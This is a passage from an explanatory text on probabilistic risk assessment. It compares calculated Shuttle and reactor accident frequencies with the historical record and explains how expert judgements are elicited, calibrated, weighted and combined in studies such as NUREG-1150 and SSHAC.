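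*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the Space Shuttle's risk at important points in the program. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12, while assessments made without this hindsight had ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 35. It also estimates that even a detailed PRA just before the Challenger flight would have found only about a fifth of the risk.

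The retrospective figures also come from a model. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of the 24 flights before Challenger, the chance of completing them all would have been only 12%. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may give too much weight to the failures that happened. John Shannon, who managed the program, told an interviewer that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, as collectSPACE reported. The exact figure may have been unknowable, but the record of rocket failures was available before Challenger flew, and it implied a risk far closer to the truth than 1 in 100,000.

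Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles fail more often than PRAs predict because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, after engineers have removed most of the early faults. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the ratio of total initial risk to the risk from known causes. It was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, 3 for the American Atlas, and 1 for Delta, which engineers developed from an existing rocket. An analyst correcting the estimate for a new vehicle could therefore defend any factor from 1 to 10.

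### Core damage, calculated and observed

For reactors, the calculations can also be compared with the actual record, and the table shows five ways to count it. Rows 1, 2 and 4 use counts that Siu and colleagues collected from other researchers. Row 3 uses a count by Benjamin and colleagues, and row 5 is the American record.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year |
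|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged power reactors worldwide, including early designs | 11 | 14,400 | 0.0008 |
| The same, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 0.0004 |
| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 0.0002 |
| Damaged boiling water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima | 3 | 1,900 | 0.0016 |
| Damaged US water-cooled reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 0.0003 |

The calculated core-damage frequencies for 61 American reactors average about 0.00005 per reactor-year. If that were the true worldwide average, we would expect 0.77 core-damage events in 15,400 reactor-years. There were six, and the chance of six or more independent events would be about 1 in 6,700. But three of the six were at Fukushima and followed the same tsunami, so they were not independent. Counting them as one accident leaves four, and the chance of four or more is 1 in 125. Excluding Fermi 1, an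 early American reactor of a different type, leaves three, and the chance of three or more is 1 in 23.

The American record alone is consistent with the calculations. At 0.00005 accidents per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is 17%. The worldwide record is stronger evidence that the calculated probabilities are too low, but only if calculations for American plants should also apply to a Soviet reactor like the one at Chernobyl.

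Benjamin and colleagues compared the worldwide record with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The record of three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is four times the estimated rate, though still within the study's upper bound. The first 4,000 reactor-years had two accidents, which is ten times the estimated rate, but a count that stops soon after an accident tends to overstate the rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a cause that the study's methods covered. Counting only that accident would make the observed rate about the same as the predicted one, but it would leave out accidents from other causes, which also endanger people living near a plant.

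Calculated frequencies also vary with analysts' practices. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, compared 11 Japanese reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation, leaving out earthquakes, tsunamis and internal floods. The Japanese average was 0.0000025 per reactor-year, about a tenth of the American one. Extra safety equipment added after Fukushima might explain a factor of two of the difference. Narukawa and colleagues suggest that failure data, modelling choices and the credit given to equipment also contribute, though they could not measure each effect.

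The lowest figure in their comparison is for a new American design, at 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, or one accident in 59 million years of operation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this analysis is seriously flawed, and that the frequency in that case is 0.0004, as in the second row of the table. The overall frequency is then about 0.000004, more than 200 times the calculated one. Reactor analysts can use the past record to choose a frequency for the case where the analysis is flawed, but collider physicists have no such record.

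### What a record can show about one plant

The earlier distribution for the two-generator plant has a median of 0.00001 accidents per year and a 95th percentile of 0.0001. Forty years without an accident would not confirm it, because a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. But an accident during those 40 years would be strong evidence against it, since the chance of one is only 0.4% even at the 95th percentile.

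A record from many plants can show whether analysts are too optimistic on average, but not which of their distributions are wrong. An average frequency of 0.00005 across 100 plants could mean that every plant has that frequency, or that 95 plants have a frequency of 0.00001 and the other five have one of 0.0008.

An analyst can still use the wider record to allow for flaws in the assessment of one plant. If the two-generator plant were a reactor, the analyst might give 90% of the weight to the calculated distribution and 10% to the worldwide frequency of 0.0004. The median would barely change, but the mean would rise from 0.000027 to 0.000064 and the 95th percentile from 0.0001 to 0.0004. With only 2% of the weight on the worldwide frequency, the 95th percentile would be 0.00014. No accident record determines whether 2% or 10% is right, so the analyst has to choose the weight and tell the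 official how much of the upper tail comes from that choice.

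## How the judgements of several experts are combined

A PRA needs distributions for many things that nobody has observed, such as how often the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps will fail after hours without cooling, or the pressure at which a particular containment building will break. Analysts ask specialists instead, but the specialists disagree, so their answers then have to be combined into one input.

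Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure. A well-known example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150. It assessed five American plants and updated the Reactor Safety Study.

### The procedure in NUREG-1150

The elicitation had nine steps:

1. *Choosing the issues.* Analysts picked the inputs that were most uncertain, mattered most to the risk and had no widely accepted data. Limits on time and money shortened the list further.
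2. *Choosing the experts.* Seven panels of 3 to 10 people came from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.
3. *Training.* Specialists in decision analysis warned the experts about overconfidence and had them practise on almanac questions, which are general-knowledge questions with known answers.
4. *Presenting the issues.* Researchers and plant staff briefed each panel, often for several days. The panel could add or drop issues, and the analysts suggested ways to break each one into smaller questions.
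5. *Separate analysis.* Each expert had one to four months to look for data and run calculations.
6. *Discussion.* The experts explained their methods to one another, but not their actual probabilities, because people in groups tend to conform.
7. *Elicitation.* Each expert usually met alone with two analysts, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the technical subject. They recorded the expert's judgements and the reasons for them.
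8. *Aggregation.* The analysts drew up a distribution for each expert and averaged them with equal weights.
9. *Review.* Each expert checked the written record of their own judgement.

In the seventh step of such a procedure, experts commonly describe a distribution by its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An engineer might give 0.002, 0.02 and 0.1 as these percentiles for the probability that the flood barrier at the two-generator plant fails in a flood. The engineer's 90% range is then 0.002 to 0.1.

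*Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* reports that about 40 experts supplied roughly 1,000 distributions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events* explains that the project's own staff acted as the panel for some less important issues. It calls the process time-consuming and expensive. The Commission also acknowledged that the final distributions for core damage and risk were subjective because many of the inputs were.

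### How criticism changed the 1987 draft

The first draft, published in February 1987, had relied mainly on in-house experts and members of the project team. It drew 55 letters, and three committees reviewed it. One of them, led by Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, included Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study.

According to the third volume of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1991), commenters objected that the procedure was not rigorous and that experts had too little say in choosing the issues and should stay within their own fields. They also thought it odd that many distributions put high weights on the most extreme values. For the final study, the NRC recruited panels from outside the project, let them change the list of issues, and replaced distributions limited to a few values with continuous ones. *Use of expert judgment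 in NUREG-1150* describes the new process as a response to the Kouts committee and to the Lewis group's earlier criticism of the Reactor Safety Study.

The NRC rejected a proposal to leave a variable out of the uncertainty analysis if experts had little or no data on it. It replied that scarce data are often the reason an issue contributes so much uncertainty. This seems right, because the analyst would still have to give the variable a value, and using a single number would make the final distribution too narrow.

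For the Surry plant in Virginia, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of core damage frequency, Surry, Unit 1 internal events appendices* gives these results per year:

| | Core damage frequency |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000068 |
| Median (approximate) | 0.00003 |
| Mean | 0.00004 |
| 95th percentile | 0.00013 |

The table gives the median of a lognormal distribution with the same 5th and 95th percentiles. The figures exclude fires, earthquakes and other external events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that interprets the results, teaches readers to ask how much of a distribution lies below a given limit instead of comparing single numbers. Under the lognormal approximation, there is about a 91% chance that Surry's true frequency is below 0.0001 per year.

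Surry was also the pressurized water reactor in the Reactor Safety Study, which had estimated 0.00006 core melts per year. The new median is lower partly because the owner had connected safety systems between the site's two reactors. The new 90% range spans a factor of 19, compared with 25 for the old one, which the Lewis group had called too narrow. Better data may justify the narrower range, or the experts may have been overconfident.

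### Delphi and other ways of reaching agreement

A panel can also settle on an answer itself, without a formula. This is called behavioural aggregation, and its simplest form is a meeting that continues until the members agree. Senior or talkative members can dominate such a meeting, and others may give in to end the argument.

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses anonymity to remove the influence of rank. A coordinator collects estimates anonymously, sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and asks for new estimates, usually over several rounds. Members can still see where the majority stands and may move towards it, so the spread of answers can narrow even if the answers are not getting closer to the truth. Suppose five panelists think that a flood barrier fails in 1% of floods, and a sixth, who has inspected it, thinks 20%. If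 the sixth moves to 2% after seeing the summary, the panel looks more certain, but it has lost the only judgement based on an inspection.

Cooke and Goossens (2008) argue in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that experts come to agree through scientific work, so agreement should not be the goal of an elicitation. Discussion is still useful for sharing evidence and correcting misunderstandings. The NUREG-1150 study kept this benefit by letting the experts discuss methods before they stated their probabilities in private.

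### How often experts' ranges miss

If experts are well calibrated, the true value should fall outside their 90% ranges one time in ten. Analysts can check this with questions from the experts' own field that have known answers. In a study of food poisoning, for example, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

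Three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Let *p* stand for these expected shares, *s* for the shares that actually fell in each interval, and *N* for the number of questions. The test statistic is

2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

This statistic is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. Comparing it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives the calibration score, which is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table shows scores for ten questions, with the remaining true values split as evenly as possible around the medians.

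| True values outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| One | 0.68 |
| Two, one at each end | 0.83 |
| Three, two at one end and one at the other | 0.31 |
| Four, two at each end | 0.10 |
| Five, three at one end and two at the other | 0.014 |

With so few questions, the test is lenient. An expert whose ranges miss the true value three or four times out of ten can still score above 0.05, the usual threshold for failure. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies would fail. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 of these studies were statistically accurate. An expert can also fail with few misses if nearly all the true values lie on the same side of the medians, so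 the miss rate can't be read directly from the failure rate. But so many failures are hard to explain unless many experts' ranges missed far more often than one time in ten.

Reactor specialists had a similar experience in 1987, when Sandia National Laboratories pressurized a scale model of a concrete containment building until it failed. Organizations from several countries had predicted where and at what pressure it would fail, but only one prediction was close, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

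Overconfidence can make experts greatly underestimate the mean frequency of rare accidents, because the mean depends heavily on the upper tail. Suppose experts give the two-generator plant a median of 0.00001 accidents per year and an error factor of 10, but 90% ranges like theirs contain the true value only half the time. If the lognormal shape and the median are right, the error factor should be about 275. The mean then rises from 0.000027 to 0.0034 accidents per year, more than a hundredfold.

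### Arithmetic and geometric means

Suppose one expert puts the frequency of an accident at 0.001 per year and another puts it at 0.000001. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 0.0005, and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.00003. The choice of mean therefore changes the combined estimate by a factor of about 16.

The arithmetic mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right. It makes sense when the experts disagree about how the plant works. For instance, one of two experts may believe that a flood would disable both generators, while the other believes the generators are safely above the river. One expert is then roughly right and the other badly wrong, and the average frequency is close to half the higher estimate. However, a single expert can raise the average as far as they like by giving a high enough estimate.

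Using the geometric mean assumes that the answers are imperfect readings of one true value, with errors as likely to divide it by ten as to multiply it by ten. This is reasonable if both experts use the same model and differ over several of its inputs. Its weakness is that very low answers can reduce it too much. If a third expert says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean falls by only a third, but the geometric mean falls from 0.00003 to 0.000001. An answer of zero would make it zero. The Reactor Safety Study's calculation for the three control rods had the same fault.

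The difference is easier to see when experts give full distributions. Suppose the first two experts each give a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10 around their own estimate. The analyst can average the two distributions, which is called linear pooling, or take the geometric mean of the experts' values at each percentile.

| Accident frequency per year | Average of the distributions | Geometric mean of the percentiles |
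|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00000017 | 0.0000032 |
| Median | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Mean | 0.0013 | 0.000084 |
| 95th percentile | 0.006 | 0.00032 |

A regulator with a limit of 0.0001 on the mean frequency would reject the plant under the first rule and approve it under the second. The second rule also replaces the experts' sharp disagreement with a moderate view that neither holds, since it puts a 59% probability on frequencies between 0.00001 and 0.0001, a range to which each expert gave less than 5%.

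The NRC had to choose how to combine expert estimates when it asked a panel of specialists how often reactor pipes of different sizes break. Its study, published in 2008, was meant to help decide how large a break a plant's emergency cooling must be able to handle. The main results used geometric means of the panelists' estimates. The staff also tried other rules and found that arithmetic averaging could give much higher means and 95th percentiles. The geometric mean kept one or two high estimates from determining the result, but it would also understate the risk if those panelists had seen a danger that the others had missed.

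Some evidence favors averaging whole distributions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) discusses the common shortcut of averaging the experts' percentiles instead. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the shortcut gives 5 to 6, which overlaps with neither. Distributions built this way failed the calibration test in 18 of 33 studies.

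Even when the decision maker wants only a best estimate, averaging the experts' medians does worse than averaging their distributions and taking the median of the result. In the salmonella study, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the correct answer of 200. Across 570 questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions first. These questions were about measurable quantities, so the results are only indirect evidence about how the methods compare for frequencies near one in a million.

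### Cooke's classical model

Both columns of the table give the two experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge uncertainty well. The experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, often about ten, from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not know them.

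Each expert gets the calibration score described above and an information score, which measures how narrow the expert's distributions are compared with a wide background distribution. The background distribution is usually uniform over a range slightly larger than the one that contains everybody's answers. The information score for one question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the four intervals, where *r* is the share of the background range in each interval, and the analyst averages this over the questions. If the background range is 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Halving the expert's range, to percentiles of 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to 1.15.

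An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. The table shows three imaginary experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| Expert | True values outside the 90% range | Typical 90% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 30 to 70 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Ben | 3 | 35 to 65 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 35% |
| Carl | 5 | 40 to 60 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 2% |

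Carl gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off also get no weight. The analyst uses software to choose the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the highest product of calibration and information scores on the seed questions, then averages the experts' distributions using the weights. In a common variant, the weights change from question to question, so that experts count for less where they give wide ranges.

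The cut-off is also meant to encourage honest answers. Cooke (2016) proves in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that, with the cut-off, experts who answer many questions can expect the greatest weight only by stating what they really believe. Without a penalty for poor calibration, they could raise their information scores by giving very narrow ranges.

Cooke and Goossens compared the methods in 45 panels. The weighted combination scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 of them. In another 15, one expert received all the weight, so the combined judgement was simply that of the panel's highest-scoring member. Equal weights did best in one panel, and the best expert did better than either combination in two.

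Several of these panels worked on the consequences of reactor accidents. In one, eight experts assessed how radioactive particles settle on dry surfaces. Their equally weighted distribution had a calibration score of 0.001, against 0.52 for the weighted one, which gave all the weight to one expert. Weighting helps only if someone on the panel is good at the task. It did not help a panel of four on how radioactive material moves through soil, because every expert and every combination scored about 0.0001.

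### Testing the weights on new questions

Cooke and Goossens measured performance on the same seed questions used to set the weights, which gives the weighted combination an unfair advantage. Cross-validation is fairer because the analyst sets the weights with some of the seed questions and tests them on the rest.

Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 in a study with ten questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, and the product of calibration and information was typically 1.63 times as high as with equal weights.

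This gain came entirely from narrower distributions. On the new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Whether the narrower distributions justify the lower calibration score depends on the decision. A company forecasting rents may prefer a range half as wide, while a reactor regulator who needs a dependable 95th percentile could reasonably prefer equal weights.

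Other researchers have obtained weaker results, according to Colson and Cooke. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and predicted its answer with weights based on the remaining questions. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

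Colson and Cooke reply that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and it lands heads in five of ten tosses. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight, and the combined probability of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The method is then tested on the removed toss, which it now predicts less well. The objection is sound, but the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

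Cooke also found that many of Lin and Cheng's scores do not match the published ones. For a panel on movable flood barriers, they give a score of 0.06, while the published score is 0.54. Cooke is defending his own method, but the discrepancies are large enough to cast doubt on Lin and Cheng's results.

### Do seed questions predict skill on the real question?

Cross-validation shows that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on other seed questions. Analysts can rarely check whether it also predicts performance on the questions of interest, because they would not need experts if the answers were available. Cooke and Goossens accept that this problem will remain for some time.

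Some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty, at least on seed questions. To test whether the differences between experts were mostly luck, Cooke and colleagues took the panel's answers to each seed question and dealt them at random to imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. The real experts' average calibration score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, whereas two or three would be expected if the differences were luck.

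Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular combination it produces in one study. For a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, they recalculated the weights using each possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

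Cooke and Goossens cite studies in which performance on almanac questions did not predict performance in an expert's own field, so they insist on seed questions from that field. But performance on seed questions may not predict performance on the questions of interest either. Seed questions have to come from the part of a field where somebody has taken measurements, while the questions of interest may concern events as rare as the rupture of a reactor vessel.

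The analyst's choice of seed questions is therefore another judgement. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and finding good seed questions takes detailed knowledge of the subject. Using equal weights avoids this work but means assuming that every expert on the panel is equally good, which the shuffling test shows is usually false. An analyst who has asked seed questions can report the results from both sets of weights with almost no extra work. If the two results fall on opposite sides of a safety limit, the official will know that the decision depends on how much to trust the seed questions.

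## When a distribution can be called expert consensus

An official who receives a pooled distribution for an accident frequency may take it for the consensus of the experts. The same curve could represent any of four things:

- the belief of one analyst, who may have consulted specialists
- the average of the distributions that a panel's members gave
- a distribution that every member of the panel accepts
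- the spread of views in a whole scientific field

Suppose half of the specialists who know the two-generator plant are sure a large flood would disable both generators, and the other half are sure it would not. Their probabilities average 50%. An analyst who can't tell which half is right might also believe 50%, but none of the specialists does, and a panel of them would accept the figure only as a description of their disagreement.

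### Four types of consensus

Earthquake specialists had to sort out these meanings after two large studies produced different results for the same reactor sites. In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served on Lewis's review of the Reactor Safety Study. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), distinguishes four types of consensus. The last column applies them to the flood.

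| Type | What all the experts agree on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model or value is correct | "A large flood would disable both generators." |
| 2 | One probability distribution expresses what each of them believes | "Each of us puts the chance at 50%." |
| 3 | One distribution represents the panel as a group | "We are evenly split." |
| 4 | One distribution represents the whole scientific community | "Our field is evenly split." |

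Most people take "consensus" to mean Type 1. The committee expected Types 1 and 2 to be rare on difficult questions and aimed for Type 4, which it thought potentially the easiest to reach. In its workshops, experts disagreed about which single model of ground shaking they would use, but their weights were remarkably similar when they could spread them over all the models.

Type 4 agreement is about what scientists believe, not about how earthquakes or floods behave. A panel can agree unanimously that its field is evenly split on what a flood would do without knowing any more about the flood itself. One analyst's belief is not a consensus of any type, and neither is an average of the panel members' views unless the members endorse it.

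### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

A seismic hazard curve is an exceedance curve for ground shaking at a site. To calculate it, analysts need to know where earthquakes start, how often they occur at each size, and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance. In the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that specialists do not agree on what causes them.

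In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites in this region for the NRC. The lab questioned many experts individually and combined their answers. EPRI studied most of the same sites, but it put its earthquake-source experts into teams. For ground shaking, a few analysts at one consulting company held workshops to gather information, then chose three models and their weights.

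The mean hazard curves from the two studies differed significantly at most sites, but the medians were much closer. Several follow-up studies did not fully explain the gap. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that such differences come mostly from how a study collects and combines judgements, and less from the earth science. This conclusion is a judgement from wide experience rather than a full diagnosis, because they chose not to search the two studies for specific errors.

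One known cause was a single expert's influence on the Livermore results. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, part of a Department of Energy standard, Livermore had recognized in 1987 that one of its ground-motion experts could dominate the upper percentiles, particularly at rock sites. Two outside specialists questioned how this expert had derived a model for the eastern United States from western data. The EPRI study, by contrast, may have understated the uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, which made its percentiles below about the 15th and above about the 85th less reliable.

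Livermore later questioned its experts again. Sobel (1993) reported the new results in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for 69 Nuclear Power Plant Sites* and explained that the purpose was to improve the experts' estimates of uncertainty. For ground motion, Livermore asked the experts to estimate the shaking at particular magnitudes and distances, instead of weighting published models as they had before. It then combined their estimates into one distribution.

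### How much weight should an outlier get?

Suppose four members of a five-person panel think that shaking strong enough to wreck a plant occurs 0.00001 times per year, and the fifth thinks it occurs 0.001 times per year. With equal weights, the mean is 0.00021, and 96% of it comes from the fifth expert. The median is still 0.00001. Two studies can therefore have similar medians and very different means.

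Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. They mention an expert in an earlier study who assigned a probability of one to earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale throughout the northwestern United States. An integrator, who combines the judgements, has no neutral reason to overrule an expert who was chosen as an equal and makes up a fifth of the panel.

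The committee's solution was to make the panel represent the whole field. If the outlier concedes that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, the integrator can reduce the outlier's weight from 1/5 to 1/100 without deciding who is right. In a more cautious version of the argument, the committee imagined adding four experts who repeat the views of the other four members, so that the outlier's view belongs to one expert in nine.

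| Weight on the fifth expert | Assumption about the field | Mean frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | One in five agrees | 0.00021 |
| 1/9 | One in nine agrees | 0.00012 |
| 1/100 | One in a hundred agrees | 0.00002 |

A regulator with a limit of 0.0001 would reject the plant in the first two cases and approve it in the last. The decision changes only because of the integrator's guess about how many scientists share a view, and integrators usually haven't checked that guess with a poll.

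The committee saw no need to reduce an expert's weight if the answer would hardly change, which it noted is usually the case for experts with low estimates. For example, if the fifth expert had said 0.0000001, cutting that expert's weight to 1/100 would raise the mean by less than a quarter, whereas cutting the weight on the high estimate lowers the mean tenfold. But an integrator who follows this advice will mostly scrutinize the experts who think the danger is high. The committee's three sponsors wrote in a foreword that they preferred reducing an outlier's weight to letting one expert drive the result. One sponsor was EPRI, whose members own the plants, though the government agencies that regulate nuclear safety took the same view.

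Under the committee's definition, a panelist whose disagreement is based on evidence, such as having inspected the flood barrier in question, is not an outlier.

### The integrator and the reviewers

Budnitz and colleagues found that earlier studies had often divided responsibility so widely among experts, analysts and stakeholders that nobody answered for the combined result. They therefore required an integrator, either one person or a small team, to take intellectual responsibility for the final distribution, which they called "owning" it.

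They also separated the roles that experts play. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator weighs all the models against the evidence. The same person may do both at different times, but has to make clear which role they are in. The integrator tries to represent the view of the "informed" technical community, meaning what the field would think if everyone in it had the same data and discussions as the people in the study.

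The committee defined four levels of study:

| Level | How the integrator learns what the field thinks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and draws on experience |
| 2 | Also talks to proponents and people with special knowledge |
| 3 | Brings them together to debate |
| 4 | Leads a panel of evaluators, who each give their own distributions |

A Level 1 study might be enough for a bridge in southern Illinois. If federal money to strengthen the bridge depended on whether large prehistoric earthquakes had struck nearby, the sponsor might pay for a Level 3 study of that question and leave everything else at Level 1. The most important projects can justify spending a million dollars or more on a study.

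In a Level 4 study, each panelist gives one set of estimates for what they believe after hearing the proponents and the other evaluators, and another for what the whole informed community would believe. The two sets can differ, because a panelist may disagree with the field. The integrator aims to weight the panelists equally, which the committee considered appropriate only if they are equally credible, have all seen the same data and models, and are an unbiased sample of the field.

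If these conditions are not met, the integrator may use unequal weights or no numerical weights. In the committee's example, two experts give different curves because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it irrelevant. The integrator decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant at very low values but can't be dismissed at moderate ones, and draws a third curve to match. The two experts comment on it, and the integrator publishes all three curves with the reasons. This procedure is open and sensible, but the third curve is hard to distinguish from the integrator's own belief.

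Every study also needs peer review. Reviewers who see only the final draft are more independent, but correcting a serious mistake at that stage may mean redoing much of the work. The committee generally preferred participatory review, in which reviewers follow the project from the start and can ask for changes along the way, though it accepted that this involvement might make them less objective. The project's leader also usually chooses the reviewers, perhaps with the sponsor, so their approval is weaker evidence than approval from critics the project did not choose.

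### Defensible interpretations or the views of the field

The committee wanted the final distribution to capture the "center, body, and range" of the informed community's interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the upper and lower limits set the range. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) still had a section on the center, body, and range of the informed technical community.

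The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018) applies the phrase to "technically defensible interpretations" instead. The integrators must still consider the data, models and methods that the wider community has proposed. They then build a distribution from whatever they find defensible, which may include new models of their own. NUREG-2255, the agency's guidance on expert elicitation, still aims to represent the technical community's views.

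The two targets can lead to different distributions. Suppose 5 of 100 specialists think an old fault near a plant is still active. A distribution of the field's views would give that possibility a weight of about 5%. Integrators who look for defensible interpretations might give it 40% if they find the evidence for activity strong, or leave it out if they think other work has refuted it.

For designing a plant, the second target makes more sense, because ground shaking depends on the state of the fault, not on how many geologists hold a particular view of it. But the result is the judgement of a small team. The 2018 guidelines describe a Level 3 study as one in which teams of integrators make the assessments after workshops with outside experts. American reactor operators used Level 3 when they reassessed their earthquake hazards after Fukushima. The results may be excellent, but it would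 be inaccurate to call them "the consensus of seismologists".

Both targets are hard to check. A survey could establish what specialists believe now, but not what they would believe after months of workshops. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission states that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the defensible interpretations. Confidence in a study therefore has to come from knowing that it followed the process and that the reviewers endorsed it.

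Budnitz and colleagues proposed one criterion for their method's success: independent groups using it should get results that overlap within their uncertainty bands. Regulators could apply this criterion by paying two teams to study the same site. The test is lenient because wide bands overlap easily and teams that read the same papers can make the same mistake, but it would still expose a method whose results depend mainly on who uses it.

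### The argument against calling the result neutral

SSHAC's process makes an analyst's choices more careful and easier to trace, but it does not remove them. A critic could therefore argue as follows:

1. Analysts choose the experts, the question, the model and the weights.
2. These choices can move the result outside its own stated range.
3. Some of the choices depend on value judgements.
4. Calling the result "expert consensus" conceals the choices.
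5. Users therefore misjudge the result and cannot hold anyone to account for it.

One project at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for storing nuclear waste, chose experts partly for their willingness to stop acting as proponents of a particular model. It could remove anyone who insisted on a single model. Such a rule keeps stubborn people from dominating a panel, and proponents can still present their case to it. But it also means that the panel's members are, by design, less committed to any one model than others in their field may be.

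McGuire (2012), in *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America*, used the bootstrap to measure the imprecision in mean hazards from several teams of experts. This statistical method creates imaginary panels by drawing members at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. In the example of the five experts, a third of the imaginary panels would leave out the outlier and have a mean of 0.00001. About a quarter would include the outlier at least twice and have a mean above 0.0004. An analyst can run this check easily, but it uses only the views already on the panel.

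Every summary requires choices, even a simple count of past accidents. The existence of choices is therefore no objection to a distribution, but it matters how much they can change the result.

Analysts' choices can change the result a great deal. In the earlier example of two experts who disagreed by a factor of 1,000, the mean under one pooling rule was four times the 95th percentile under the other. But the critic's claim that this can happen doesn't show that every published range is too narrow. Livermore's wide range and EPRI's narrower one came from the same field, and their medians were fairly close. Analysts can find out whether a particular result is fragile by changing the main choices one at a time.

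### Value judgements and inductive risk

The most disputed claim is that some of the choices depend on values. Regulators clearly need values to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is less obvious that analysts need them to estimate the risk.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

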